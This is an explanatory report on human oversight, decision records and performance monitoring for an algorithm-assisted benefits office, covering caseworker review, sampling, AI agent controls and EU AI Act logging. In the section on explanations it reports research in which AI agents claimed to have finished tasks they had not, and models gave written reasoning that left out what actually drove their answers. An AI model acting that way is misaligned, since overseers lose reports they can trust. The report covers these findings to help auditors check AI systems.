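Reviewers need more than the model's inputs and score, because with only those they can check little beyond the arithmetic. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a warehouse employee whom an algorithm flags as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a human could quickly see that he had been at the dentist. In the benefits office, the caseworker should be able to open every source document, correct a wrong input and phone the claimant. Caseworkers should call sparingly, as the Dutch authority also warns that a request for more information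 can burden the person who receives it. A risk score in neutral colors is better than a red one, which can suggest guilt.

*Competence.* A useful test in the Dutch draft is whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. They also need to know how often it is wrong and in what kinds of case. Few people are expert in both benefit law and statistics, so the draft suggests a team in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the system. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors when their training includes examples.

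A reviewer may have the formal right to override a decision but no practical way to do it. In another Dutch example, a manager gets an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown her how to change the record. Sterz and colleagues would call her choice a pseudo-option. The benefits office can test whether overrides work before launch by overriding a few dummy claims and checking that the letter and the payment both change.

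Reviewers need to be able to change an outcome without being penalized. When Poland's public employment services introduced a profiling algorithm, the staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", and staff rarely corrected them.

Paperwork can discourage overrides just as a threat can. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can justify the change. In the benefits office's earlier figures, the 20 caseworkers rightly override 60 recommendations a day and wrongly override 18, or about four each. If each override needs a five-minute form and agreement needs one click, a caseworker spends about 20 minutes a day on forms, enough time to handle two claims. The office could instead ask for two sentences of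 reasons for every refused claim, whether or not the model recommended refusal.

The office can still check its caseworkers. The Dutch draft calls for organizations to assess the quality of reviews, but warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. The simplest way to assess reviews without discouraging such questions is to treat a missed error exactly like a mistaken override, so that agreeing with the model is no safer for the caseworker than overriding it. Targets also matter. A caseworker whose bonus depends on speed has what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict, because looking for errors slows her down.

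### Showing the output before or after

Most screens show the caseworker the model's recommendation first. The alternative is to have her read the file and record a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation. She can then change her decision, but the system keeps both versions.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues compared giving people AI advice before and after they made their own judgment. Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when it came first. Research that Sterz and colleagues cite also found that making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly counters anchoring. These experiments don't show how the effect holds up after a reviewer has handled 50 claims a day for a year.

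Having caseworkers judge a claim before they see the model's answer has drawbacks. Sterz and colleagues note that users like this approach less. Caseworkers who resent the extra step can defeat it by entering "refuse" on every claim and waiting for the model's answer. Judging first also takes time, and the 20 caseworkers can decide only 600 of their 1,000 daily claims unaided.

People who have committed to an answer may also reject good advice. Suppose judging first raises the catch rate from 60 to 75 percent but also raises the false override rate from 2 to 4 percent (these rates are invented). If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims a day, the office would make 25 + 36 = 61 wrong decisions a day, up from 58. An office that changes the order therefore has to measure both rates. It might still reasonably accept 61 errors if fewer of them were wrongful refusals.

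Hiding only the model's verdict, such as "refuse", may achieve little, because a caseworker can still anchor on the model's income figure. For the order of review to matter, the office has to hide every figure that required judgment until she has worked out her own.

A sensible compromise is to have caseworkers judge claims before seeing the model's recommendation for possible refusals, where a mistake would do the most harm, and for a random share of the other claims. The random share also helps hide the recommendation, because a caseworker who received only proposed refusals would know what the model had recommended as soon as a claim arrived.

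### How much ten people can review

All of this takes time. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not specify a minimum because the right amount depends on the decision, but an office can at least work out how much time it has.

Suppose the benefits office moves half of its caseworkers to other work. The ten who remain each have six productive hours a day after meetings, breaks and messages, or 3,600 minutes between them. With 1,000 claims a day, they have 3.6 minutes per claim. If the office then takes over two neighboring regions and the caseload rises to 3,000 claims a day, they have 72 seconds per claim, enough to read the recommendation and perhaps open one payslip. Each caseworker would sign 300 decisions a day, and a court could easily conclude from the timestamps that the signatures were symbolic.

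The office could spend the same 3,600 minutes differently. Suppose the model proposes refusing 300 of the 3,000 claims and granting the other 2,700. Caseworkers could spend ten minutes on each proposed refusal, for a total of 3,000 minutes. They could use the remaining 600 minutes to review 60 proposed grants, picked at random by the software, for ten minutes each. The other 2,640 grants would go out without review.

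Whether 60 is enough depends on what the sample is for. If a share *p* of the grants is wrong and the office checks *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no wrong grant at all is approximately

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of grants are wrong, the chance that a day's sample of 60 contains no errors is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. On roughly three days in ten, the office would see a clean sample even though 54 wrong grants went out that day. The sample is therefore a poor way to detect errors within a day, but a decent one over five days, when it grows to 300 and the chance of missing every error falls to about 0.2 percent.

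The formula assumes that caseworkers recognize each wrong grant they see. If they recognize only 60 percent, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 48 percent for a day and 2.7 percent for a week.

Random sampling also works badly for errors concentrated in small groups. Suppose 100 of the 2,700 grants go to newly self-employed drivers and 30 of those are wrong. A sample of 60 would contain about two of the drivers, and on half of all days it would miss all 30 errors. If the office reserved 15 of the 60 places for this group, it would miss them all only about one day in 200. The office must then weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate for grants, because drivers make up a much larger share of the sample than of the caseload.

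Sampling can't protect individual claimants. On an average day it finds one of the 54 wrong grants, and some of the other claimants will later be told to repay money they have already spent. The office should also count a grant of less than the claimant asked for as a refusal, because otherwise underpaid claimants will be in the group that hardly anybody checks.

This plan also brings legal obligations. The ICO counts approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a significant decision, so an English office following the plan would make 2,640 solely automated decisions a day and owe all of those claimants the Article 22C safeguards. Any decisions based on health data would have to meet further conditions. In an EU country, the office would normally need a law that authorizes automatic grants. Meeting these requirements may be a nuisance, but it is better than having ten people sign 3,000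 decisions without meaningfully reviewing them.

### Deciding which claims get a person

The plan selects claims for caseworkers by what is at stake, with refusals first. Many systems instead select by the model's confidence, so that people spend their time where the model is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a refined version called conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Software makes the decision if the set contains only "grant", and a caseworker makes it if the set contains both "grant" and "refuse".

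The 95 percent is an average over claims that resemble the ones the developers used to set up the method. It may be far lower for the self-employed drivers, and drift can make it wrong for everyone. Confidence also doesn't account for faults earlier in the process. If the document software misreads a pension, the model can still report complete confidence in its recommendation. Such claims would reach a caseworker only through the random sample, so an office that routes by confidence needs the sample more than one that doesn't.

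Every routing rule draws on the same reviewer time. If the office adds a ten-minute review of each of the 90 grants closest to the model's threshold, that takes 900 minutes. If the sample stays at 60, the time for each proposed refusal then falls from ten minutes to seven.

The staffing plan needs to include time for escalation. Caseworkers might pass a claim to a senior colleague if the documents contradict each other, if a refusal could make someone lose their home, or if the caseworker still disagrees with the model's recommendation about a refusal after seeing the reasons for it. If 5 percent of the 360 reviewed claims qualify and each takes 20 minutes, those 18 claims take 360 minutes, which is one person's entire day. The other nine people then have nine minutes for each first review. If the office doesn't plan for this time, caseworkers will stop escalating claims because nobody will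 be free to take them.

Routing can raise a legal question because it treats people differently before anybody has looked at their case. In the Netherlands, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) accepted that software may select tax returns and benefit applications for human review, under certain conditions. The government's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025) similarly accept selection if consequences follow only after meaningful human handling. Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025) records that a member of parliament had already asked whether *SCHUFA* was stricter than this. The benefits office can reduce its legal risk by continuing to pay existing claimants while it reviews them. If it froze payments for everyone the model selected, the selection itself would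 harm them.

### When an AI agent takes many steps

So far, the model has produced one recommendation per claim. An AI agent can work through a claim by itself. It might read the documents, look up tax records, write to the claimant about a missing payslip, calculate the entitlement and draft the letter. If each claim takes 25 steps, 1,000 claims a day involve 25,000 steps, and ten caseworkers approving every step would have less than nine seconds for each.

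Reviewing only the final letter comes too late for some errors. Even if each step is right 99.5 percent of the time and errors are independent, about 12 percent of claims will contain at least one wrong step. Some of these errors leave no trace in the finished file. If an agent never asks for a missing payslip, the file will look complete but show a lower income history, and a caseworker who reads the agent's summary will have no reason to suspect a gap. The draft rules in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) recognized this problem, and their presumption of influence also covered outputs that screen the data a decision-maker sees.

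Darapaneni and colleagues propose "action control", which limits what an agent may do at the moment it acts. Ordinary access control governs only which data the agent can reach, while action control also governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. The benefits office could set those limits according to how easily staff can undo a step.

| Step | Can staff undo it? | Control |
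|---|---|---|
| Read the file and look up this claimant's tax record | Yes | No approval, but no access to other people's records |
| Ask the claimant for a document | Mostly | Approved templates, with a random check |
| Contact an employer or landlord | No, since it reveals the claim | A caseworker approves it first |
| Grant the claim in full | Partly, since overpayments are hard to recover | Automatic up to a fixed amount, with the random sample |
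| Refuse, reduce or stop a payment, or close a claim | Often too late to prevent harm | A caseworker decides |

Closing a claim belongs in the last row, even though it looks administrative. Under the ICO's draft guidance, software that only applies a simple rule set by a person is not itself making a decision. "Close the claim if there is no reply in 30 days" might be such a rule. An agent that reads a reply, judges it inadequate and closes the claim has made a decision, because it has evaluated the information in the reply.

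For proposed refusals, the caseworker's ten minutes could also be split into two reviews. She might spend four minutes after the agent has gathered evidence, looking at what it searched for and failed to find, and six on the proposed decision. The first review would let her correct the file before the agent bases a calculation on it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says more generally that involvement is less meaningful when a person only checks the finished output. The office would have to test whether two short reviews catch more errors than one long one, and evidence on how well people supervise long chains of agent steps still seems thin.

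A daily cap on proposed refusals would protect the caseworkers' review time. The plan allows ten minutes each for 300 refusals a day. If an update leads the agent to propose 500, caseworkers have only six minutes for each, on the day when the agent is most likely to be wrong. With a cap, the extra cases wait, existing payments continue, and the analyst finds out why the number jumped before anyone receives a letter.

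## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

If an update makes an agent propose 500 refusals in a day instead of 300, the analyst can find the cause only if the office has kept more than its final letters. A tribunal judge hearing one claimant's appeal and a parliamentary committee asking about 40 refused seasonal workers also depend on the office's records, but each needs different information.

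Unlike the judge, who needs everything that bore on one claim, the committee needs a few facts about every claim, including the ones the office granted. It can't interpret forty refusals in March until it knows whether 50 or 400 seasonal workers applied, and how often the office refused other people with similar incomes. An office that keeps detailed records only for refusals can't work this out. Neither can one that never recorded which claimants were seasonal workers, because somebody would have to read thousands of old files and guess.

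### One refused claim

The invented record below concerns a seasonal worker. She qualifies if her monthly income averages no more than €1,200 over three months. The caseworker makes a provisional decision before seeing the model's recommendation.

| Field | What the office recorded | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as seen at the time | Seven payslip images, uploaded March 9, 2026; the document software reads total earnings of €4,200 | Did the model work from the right facts? |
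| Versions and settings | Model 4.2, document software 2.8, benefit rules of January 1, refusal threshold 70 percent | Did the fault arrive with an update, and which one? |
| Output and confidence | Income €1,400 a month; refuse; 94 percent | Did the caseworker follow the model or depart from it? |
| What the screen showed | Recommendation and income at the top, payslips behind a link, no warning about duplicates | What could the caseworker have noticed? |
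| First judgment | March 10, 10:09: income €1,150, grant | Did the recommendation change her mind? |
| Time and actions | Seven minutes before the recommendation, all files opened; 40 seconds after it, none reopened | Did she look into the disagreement? |
| Final decision | 10:10, caseworker 14: refuse | Who decided, and what? |
| Reasons | "Average income of €1,400 is above the limit" | On what ground did the office refuse? |
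| Later outcome | Two months behind on rent by May | What harm followed? |
| Appeal | Filed April 7; on October 20 the tribunal reversed the refusal because one €750 payslip was in the file twice | Did anyone find the decision wrong, and why? |

The claimant had uploaded one of her six payslips twice, and the document software counted both copies. The six payslips add up to €3,450, or €1,150 a month, so she qualified. The caseworker had reached the right answer on her own but changed it within 40 seconds.

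Without the caseworker's first judgment, the file would look like an ordinary refusal that took her nearly eight minutes. An auditor would probably blame the document software, recommend a check for duplicates and miss that the caseworker deferred to the model without reopening a file. One such case proves little about her, but it would be worth investigating if the office's caseworkers did the same in 70 of 80 disagreements.

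The office has to keep a copy of the input, not just a link to the live file, because somebody will probably delete the duplicate after the appeal. An auditor who opens the file in November would then find six payslips and an income of €1,150, and nothing to explain why the model calculated €1,400.

The settings are easy to forget because a manager can change them without changing the model. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator who has only the score can't tell whether the error came from the model or the threshold. The paper also points out that many logs hold enough information to replay a decision but not to judge it. In the benefits office, an auditor could use the first three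 fields to reproduce the recommendation to refuse, but not to find out whether anyone had reason to doubt it.

Solozobov concedes that such data cannot show whether a reviewer's intervention was substantive or just a formality. The first judgment and the timings provide some evidence of this, but its strength varies. Forty seconds without opening a file is good evidence that the caseworker didn't recheck the payslips, while seven minutes with the files open is weaker evidence that she read them, since she may have been on the phone.

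The last two fields are filled in months later, if at all. They usually stay blank for claimants who never appeal, and a blank doesn't mean the decision was right.

### Reviewing the whole process

Even this record doesn't show why the office bought document software that misses duplicates, whether anybody tested it, or why the designers put the payslips behind a link. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organizations should also record such choices. They call a process reviewable if its records let someone assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

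The process can be divided into four stages. For the benefits office, records of commissioning would include the reasons for wanting a model, the impact assessment and the vendor contract. Records of model building would cover the choice of training data, the handling of missing values and the test results. Records of decision-making would cover staff training, the claim record and what happens after each decision. Records of investigation would cover the office's audits, their findings, and what the office disclosed and to whom.

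The idea comes from English administrative law. The courts mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, for example by considering the relevant facts and getting them right, and seldom whether the result was the best one. A judge can ask the same about a decision made with AI by looking at which data the designers selected, what went into the model and how the official used the output. The judge usually doesn't need an explanation of how the model works internally.

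Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. If the benefits office's manual tells caseworkers to resolve any difference between their own income figure and the model's, that shows only what the office wanted them to do. They also warn against recording everything, since irrelevant material can overwhelm an investigator. An incomplete record, though, can lead the investigator to the wrong culprit. An organization should therefore start by identifying who will need an account and what they will want to know. The framework is a legal and conceptual argument, and Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether investigators who have such records find more faults.

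### Why explanations are weaker evidence

Much research on accountability has instead tried to explain model outputs, for example by estimating how much each input contributed to a score. For the seasonal worker, such a method would show that the model recommended refusal mainly because her income was above the limit. This explanation is correct but doesn't help her, because the fault arose before the model received the income figure. It also leaves the claimant to work out what went wrong, which Cobbe and colleagues object to.

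Explanations can reveal things that a log doesn't. If the model gave weight to claimants' postcodes, a record of inputs and outputs for one claim wouldn't show it, while a good explanation method might. But an office that has kept the inputs and the model version can run an explanation method years later, whereas it can record what was on the screen only at the time of the decision.

A language model's explanation of its own decision is even weaker evidence, because it is just more output. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then favored "A" on new questions, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether a stated reason affected the answer.

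Agents can also misreport their own actions. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites tests in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. It also cites a study of 3,600 medical cases in which groups of AI agents sometimes mentioned key evidence early in a discussion but left it out of their conclusion. The office should keep an agent's stated reasoning but treat it as a claim to check. If the agent wrote that it had consulted the tax register, the log of its requests to the register will show whether it did.

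### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules will apply to systems like the benefits office's from December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified a result. It doesn't require a benefits model's logs to name the caseworker or record her first judgment.

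Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial rules already require.

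The six-month minimum would not have helped the seasonal worker. The office refused her claim on March 10, so it could have deleted the logs on September 10, 40 days before the tribunal decided her appeal. The office would have trouble arguing that six months suited a system whose decisions people can appeal, but the Act has no explicit rule on this.

Both articles also cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically. The caseworker's reasons are in the office's case software, so a different rule would have to protect them. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the office may control hardly any logs, so its contract should entitle it to copies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to have evidence of human oversight beyond an organizational chart, including a named reviewer, her authority, what prompts her to intervene, and a record of what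 happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes the progress of two draft standards on logging. By June 2026, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The catalogue entries for the European editions give publication dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the first rules apply.

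The European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning so that a regulator or the provider can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The seasonal worker's claim might well pass that test, although the decision was wrong. The international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is somewhat broader. Its definition of auditability covers the use of an AI system as well as its operation, and it includes human intervention among the events that should trigger a log entry. However, the log contents listed in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, are mostly technical, such as error codes and retry attempts.

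A separate European standard on human oversight may cover more of what the caseworker does. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists it as still under development. Outsiders have had trouble following this work, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

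The European draft is stricter than the Act on log retention. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must design it so that its logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. An eviction after a wrongful refusal could plausibly count as irreversible harm.

### Language models and agents

A conventional model usually gives the same output for the same input, so an office can replay a claim if it has kept the input, the model version and the settings. A language model's input includes the whole prompt, with standing instructions that the office may edit every week. It also includes any documents the software retrieved. If the agent looked up a passage of the benefits manual, the office should store that passage, because the manual will change.

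The log also needs every request the agent sends to other software (a tool call) and the reply. Suppose the agent queries the tax register, the connection fails, and the agent carries on as if the claimant had no registered income. If the office stores only the request, an auditor can't tell whether the search failed or found no income.

Some of the most important errors are omissions, such as failing to send a letter asking for a missing payslip. The European draft sensibly counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. Software can record such an event only if somebody has specified the expectation in advance, such as that every gap in the payslips leads to a letter within two days. Nobody will think of all these expectations before launch. The international draft states that people cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so the office should revise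 its list of fields after each incident.

Seck argues that most agents' audit trails are pieced together afterwards from prompts and outputs. In his design, the agent works in separate steps, such as retrieving, classifying and verifying, and the software records each result in a ledger as part of running the step. He tested the design on 11 insurance appeals. Two ordinary agents each made five or six wrong decisions that took effect without being flagged for human review, while his design made none. The test was tiny, and it did not examine whether the ledger helped anyone reconstruct a decision.

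Splitting the work among several agents makes reconstruction harder because each agent may decide part of the outcome and several companies may hold the evidence. Solozobov divides a decision record into six groups of fields and estimates that simple rule-based software can fill five, while a system of agents can fill none completely without extra measures. These estimates come from analysis, not from trials on working systems. The office can attach the claim number to every request so that it can match the records later, but there will still be gaps if an outside company deletes its part after a month.

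Vendors can also replace a model without changing the product name, so the office should record the exact version identifier returned with each output. The identifier is only as reliable as the vendor's labeling, so the office could also run the same 50 old claims every night and store the results. A sudden shift in the results would help date an unannounced update, although normal variation could hide a small one.

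That variation arises because language models usually choose words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how the hardware performs the calculations can change an answer. If an agent would refuse a particular claim on 60 percent of runs, an auditor who reruns a logged refusal once has a 40 percent chance of seeing a grant and could wrongly conclude that somebody falsified the log. The stored output is the evidence of what happened, while reruns help estimate how close the decision was. If the agent refuses in 12 of 20 reruns, the claimant lost partly by chance, and a tribunal would want to know that. But reruns need the old version of the model, and a vendor that keeps it for only six months after an update may have withdrawn it before the appeal is heard.

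### What the records cost

Storage is the easiest cost to control. Suppose each claim has 2 megabytes of scanned documents and the agent's log stores them again at each of 25 steps. With 1,000 claims a day, that comes to 50 gigabytes a day, or 11 terabytes in a year of 220 working days. If the office stores each document once and refers to it at every step, the total falls to 440 gigabytes a year. Solozobov also describes tiers, with brief records for most decisions and complete ones for a selection, but the office has to decide which decisions get complete records before it knows where the faults are. Keeping complete records for all refusals and a random sample of grants seems a reasonable compromise.

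Privacy is a harder problem, because the seasonal worker's record contains her payslips and her rent arrears. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could interest law enforcement or surveillance programs. The office can limit who may open them, log every access, and store the documents separately from the coded fields. It might delete the documents a few months after the last possible appeal and keep the coded fields for several years to study patterns. The coded fields aren't anonymous, since someone who knows the claimant could recognize her from her exact earnings and dates. If someone finds a fault after the office has deleted the payslips, the coded fields may help to identify the people affected, but nobody can recheck their claims from the file.

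The same record shows that caseworker 14 spent 40 seconds on a disagreement, and a manager could easily use such timings to rank staff. As the Polish employment offices described earlier show, staff who know their changes are recorded may stop making them. The benefits office could replace names with codes that only internal audit can reverse, give managers figures only for whole teams, and agree with the union that timings will not affect pay. In an office of 20 people, shift patterns can still reveal who a caseworker is. If the office used an AI tool to rate caseworkers from the logs, that tool could be high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 26(7) would then require the office to inform the caseworkers and their representatives before using it.

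Reasons become useless as evidence when caseworkers paste in a standard sentence. The office can require each reason to name a document and a figure, and it can ask for a short reason with the first judgment, before the caseworker can copy the model's answer. Software can flag identical wording, but the same reason may be correct for a hundred people with savings above the limit, and a caseworker could use a chatbot to vary the wording. Comparing the reason with the rest of the record is more informative. In the example, this comparison shows that the caseworker gave €1,400 as the income a minute after working out €1,150.

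Finally, the office holds the records by which others will judge it, and it may be tempted to change them. A common protection, which Seck's design also uses, is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short code that acts as a fingerprint. The office computes a fingerprint for each record *r* together with the fingerprint of the record before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes a record, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. But an office that controls the whole chain can change a record and recompute every later fingerprint within seconds. To guard against this, it should send the latest fingerprint each evening to a body it doesn't control, such as the national audit office. If someone then altered a March 10 record in April, the chain would no longer match the fingerprint sent on March 10.

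A hash chain can conflict with the duty to delete personal data, because removing a record breaks the chain. The office can avoid this by keeping payslips and other personal details outside the chain and storing only their fingerprints in it. It should add a long random number to each item before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could discover an income figure by trying every plausible amount. The office can then delete an item and its random number without breaking the chain.

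The chain can't show whether an entry was true when somebody made it, or whether the office left a decision out. Auditors can look for missing records by comparing the log with outside evidence. If the postal contractor billed for 1,000 decision letters on a day with only 997 records, the office has three decisions to account for.

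## Detecting changes in performance

The analyst at the benefits office can use these records to check whether the workflow is getting worse, but she has few established methods to follow. In 2025, the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after launch, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people and the system interact, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society.

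Workshop participants lacked trusted standards, correct answers to check outputs against, and staff with the right skills. Some did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly. Human-AI interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that research has neglected it. They list feedback loops between people and AI as a particular gap. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", a change in how people behave because they use a system. A fall in the caseworkers' catch rate from 60 to 10 percent would be an example.

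The workshops also left open who should monitor and how often, with one participant asking, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" In the benefits office, monitoring is the analyst's job, but she needs the vendor's help because only the vendor can see whether other customers have the same error. How often she should check depends on how quickly a fault can cause harm and how many claims she needs to distinguish a fault from chance variation.

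### Setting a baseline

A baseline is a record of normal performance that the analyst can compare with later figures. The best time to start one is before caseworkers see any recommendations. Hospitals do this by running a model in silent mode, in which it processes real cases but clinicians don't see the output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a medical imaging platform that requires a silent-mode run for every model.

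The benefits office could run its model silently for eight weeks. Its 20 caseworkers can decide 600 claims a day unaided, so this would produce 24,000 claims with both a model recommendation and a caseworker decision that the model could not have influenced. The analyst would learn the usual spread of scores and the refusal rate for each type of claim. If senior staff re-examined a random sample, she would also have error rates for the model and for caseworkers working alone.

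Silent mode can't show how caseworkers respond to recommendations, so the baseline for agreement rates and review times has to come from the first weeks of live use. Caseworkers are probably more careful in those weeks than they will be later, but this is acceptable because the analyst wants to know if they become less careful.

The baseline must also cover the same kinds of cases as the later figures. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports on a model that ran in a hospital's live record system and predicted death after surgery. It performed slightly worse than the original model, and the difference was statistically significant. But the original data included outpatients and the live study covered inpatients, so some of the decline may reflect the different mix of patients.

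A baseline that moves forward every month can hide a slow decline. If the refusal rate rises by half a percentage point a month, no month looks unusual compared with the one before, but a rate of 20 percent reaches 32 percent after two years. The analyst should keep the original baseline. For seasonal workers, she should also compare each March with the previous March.

### Telling different changes apart

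The arrival of claims from self-employed drivers, described earlier, is a change in the inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. The link between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that a claim that looks the same as before now has a different right answer. Statisticians call this concept drift. For example, employers might start paying part of wages in vouchers, so that a payslip for €1,100 no longer means an income of €1,100. Human behavior can also change while the claims and their right answers stay the same.

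Each change tends to leave different signs.

| What changed | Spread of the model's scores | Model errors among re-examined claims with similar scores | Agreement between caseworkers and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Shifts | About the same | May move either way |
| Link between inputs and outcomes | Often stays the same | Rise | Falls if caseworkers notice |
| Caseworkers' behavior | Stays the same | Stay the same | Often rises |

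The signs can overlap. The drivers' claims change the inputs, and the model also judges them badly, so errors rise too. The table is most useful for deciding where to look first. A software update can produce any of the signs in the first two rows, and the nightly run of 50 stored claims is the quickest way to check for an update.

The senior caseworkers who re-examine claims can also change their standards. If they become stricter in June, the measured error rate will change even if nothing else does. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) addresses a similar problem in hospitals where one AI system judges another's output. It recommends having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases, since any difference in the scores must come from the judge. Fixed cases cannot show whether the judge is reliable on current patients, so clinicians should also review new cases. The benefits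 office could do the same by mixing a few old files with settled answers into its senior caseworkers' monthly sample.

### The population stability index

Banks have long had to monitor models before they know the outcomes, because it can take a year to find out whether a borrower defaults. Many use the population stability index, which measures how far the spread of scores, or of an input such as income, has moved from the baseline. The analyst divides claims into bands and adds up, over all bands:

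(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the benefits office groups its 1,000 daily claims into bands by the model's score, and the model recommends refusing those in the high band.

| Score band | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
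| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. The office would therefore get no alert, even though the high band has grown by half, from 200 proposed refusals a day to 300. If claims kept moving from the low band to the high one, the index would not reach 0.1 until there were about 327 proposed refusals a day.

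Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. How much the index varies by chance depends on the number of cases and bands. With three bands and 1,000 claims, it would exceed 0.006 by chance on only about one day in 20, so 0.063 is almost certainly a real change. For a group with 40 claims a week, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about one week in seven. But with enough data, a significance test used alone flags changes too small to matter.

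The index also can't show why a shift happened. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Each person then has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. In the benefits office, document software that starts counting payslips twice would likewise make claimants look richer. Shifts in two inputs can also cancel out in the average score, so the analyst should check important inputs separately.

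The index is a reasonable way to screen dozens of inputs, but a simple count of proposed refusals is better for detecting changes that directly affect claimants.

### Choosing measures that match the use

A study of the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) shows how much detecting a change in performance depends on the measure used. The VA's Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than 5 million patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original formula and compared them with patients' outcomes, using 27.8 million observations, one per patient per year.

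The algorithm's accuracy was 89.9 percent at both the start and end of the period. But among patients in the top tenth, whom the VA treats as high risk, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. This meant about 18,288 more false alarms in the final year. Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few patients have either outcome. An algorithm that flagged nobody would have been 97 percent accurate in the final year.

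Kolla and colleagues found little drift before the pandemic. Over the whole study, the share of patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, with most of the drop between the counts of March 2019 and March 2020. Care also changed during the pandemic, for instance with more telehealth. The fall in outcomes explains most of the increase in false alarms. The score always flags a tenth of patients, and it kept finding about 48 percent of those who went into hospital or died. Because there were about a fifth fewer of these patients to find, the share of correct flags also had to fall by about a fifth, even though the algorithm still ranked patients about as well as before. In an older example of a change during the pandemic, a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts in the early months.

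A manager who watches only a headline figure can miss a change in how well the flags perform. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which barely moved between 2018 and 2020, from 2.9 to 2.8 percent. Among those who received it, however, the share whose high-risk flags were false alarms rose from 61 to 69 percent.

The study did not measure whether the link between inputs and outcomes changed, and it could not detect seasonal drift because it scored performance only once a year, in December. The benefits office should measure wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, since overall accuracy can hide a change in either.

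### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The VA knows its outcomes after 90 days, but the seasonal worker whom the benefits office refused on March 10 did not win her appeal until October 20. If an update had caused the error and the analyst had relied on appeals to find it, the office would have decided about 160,000 more claims by then.

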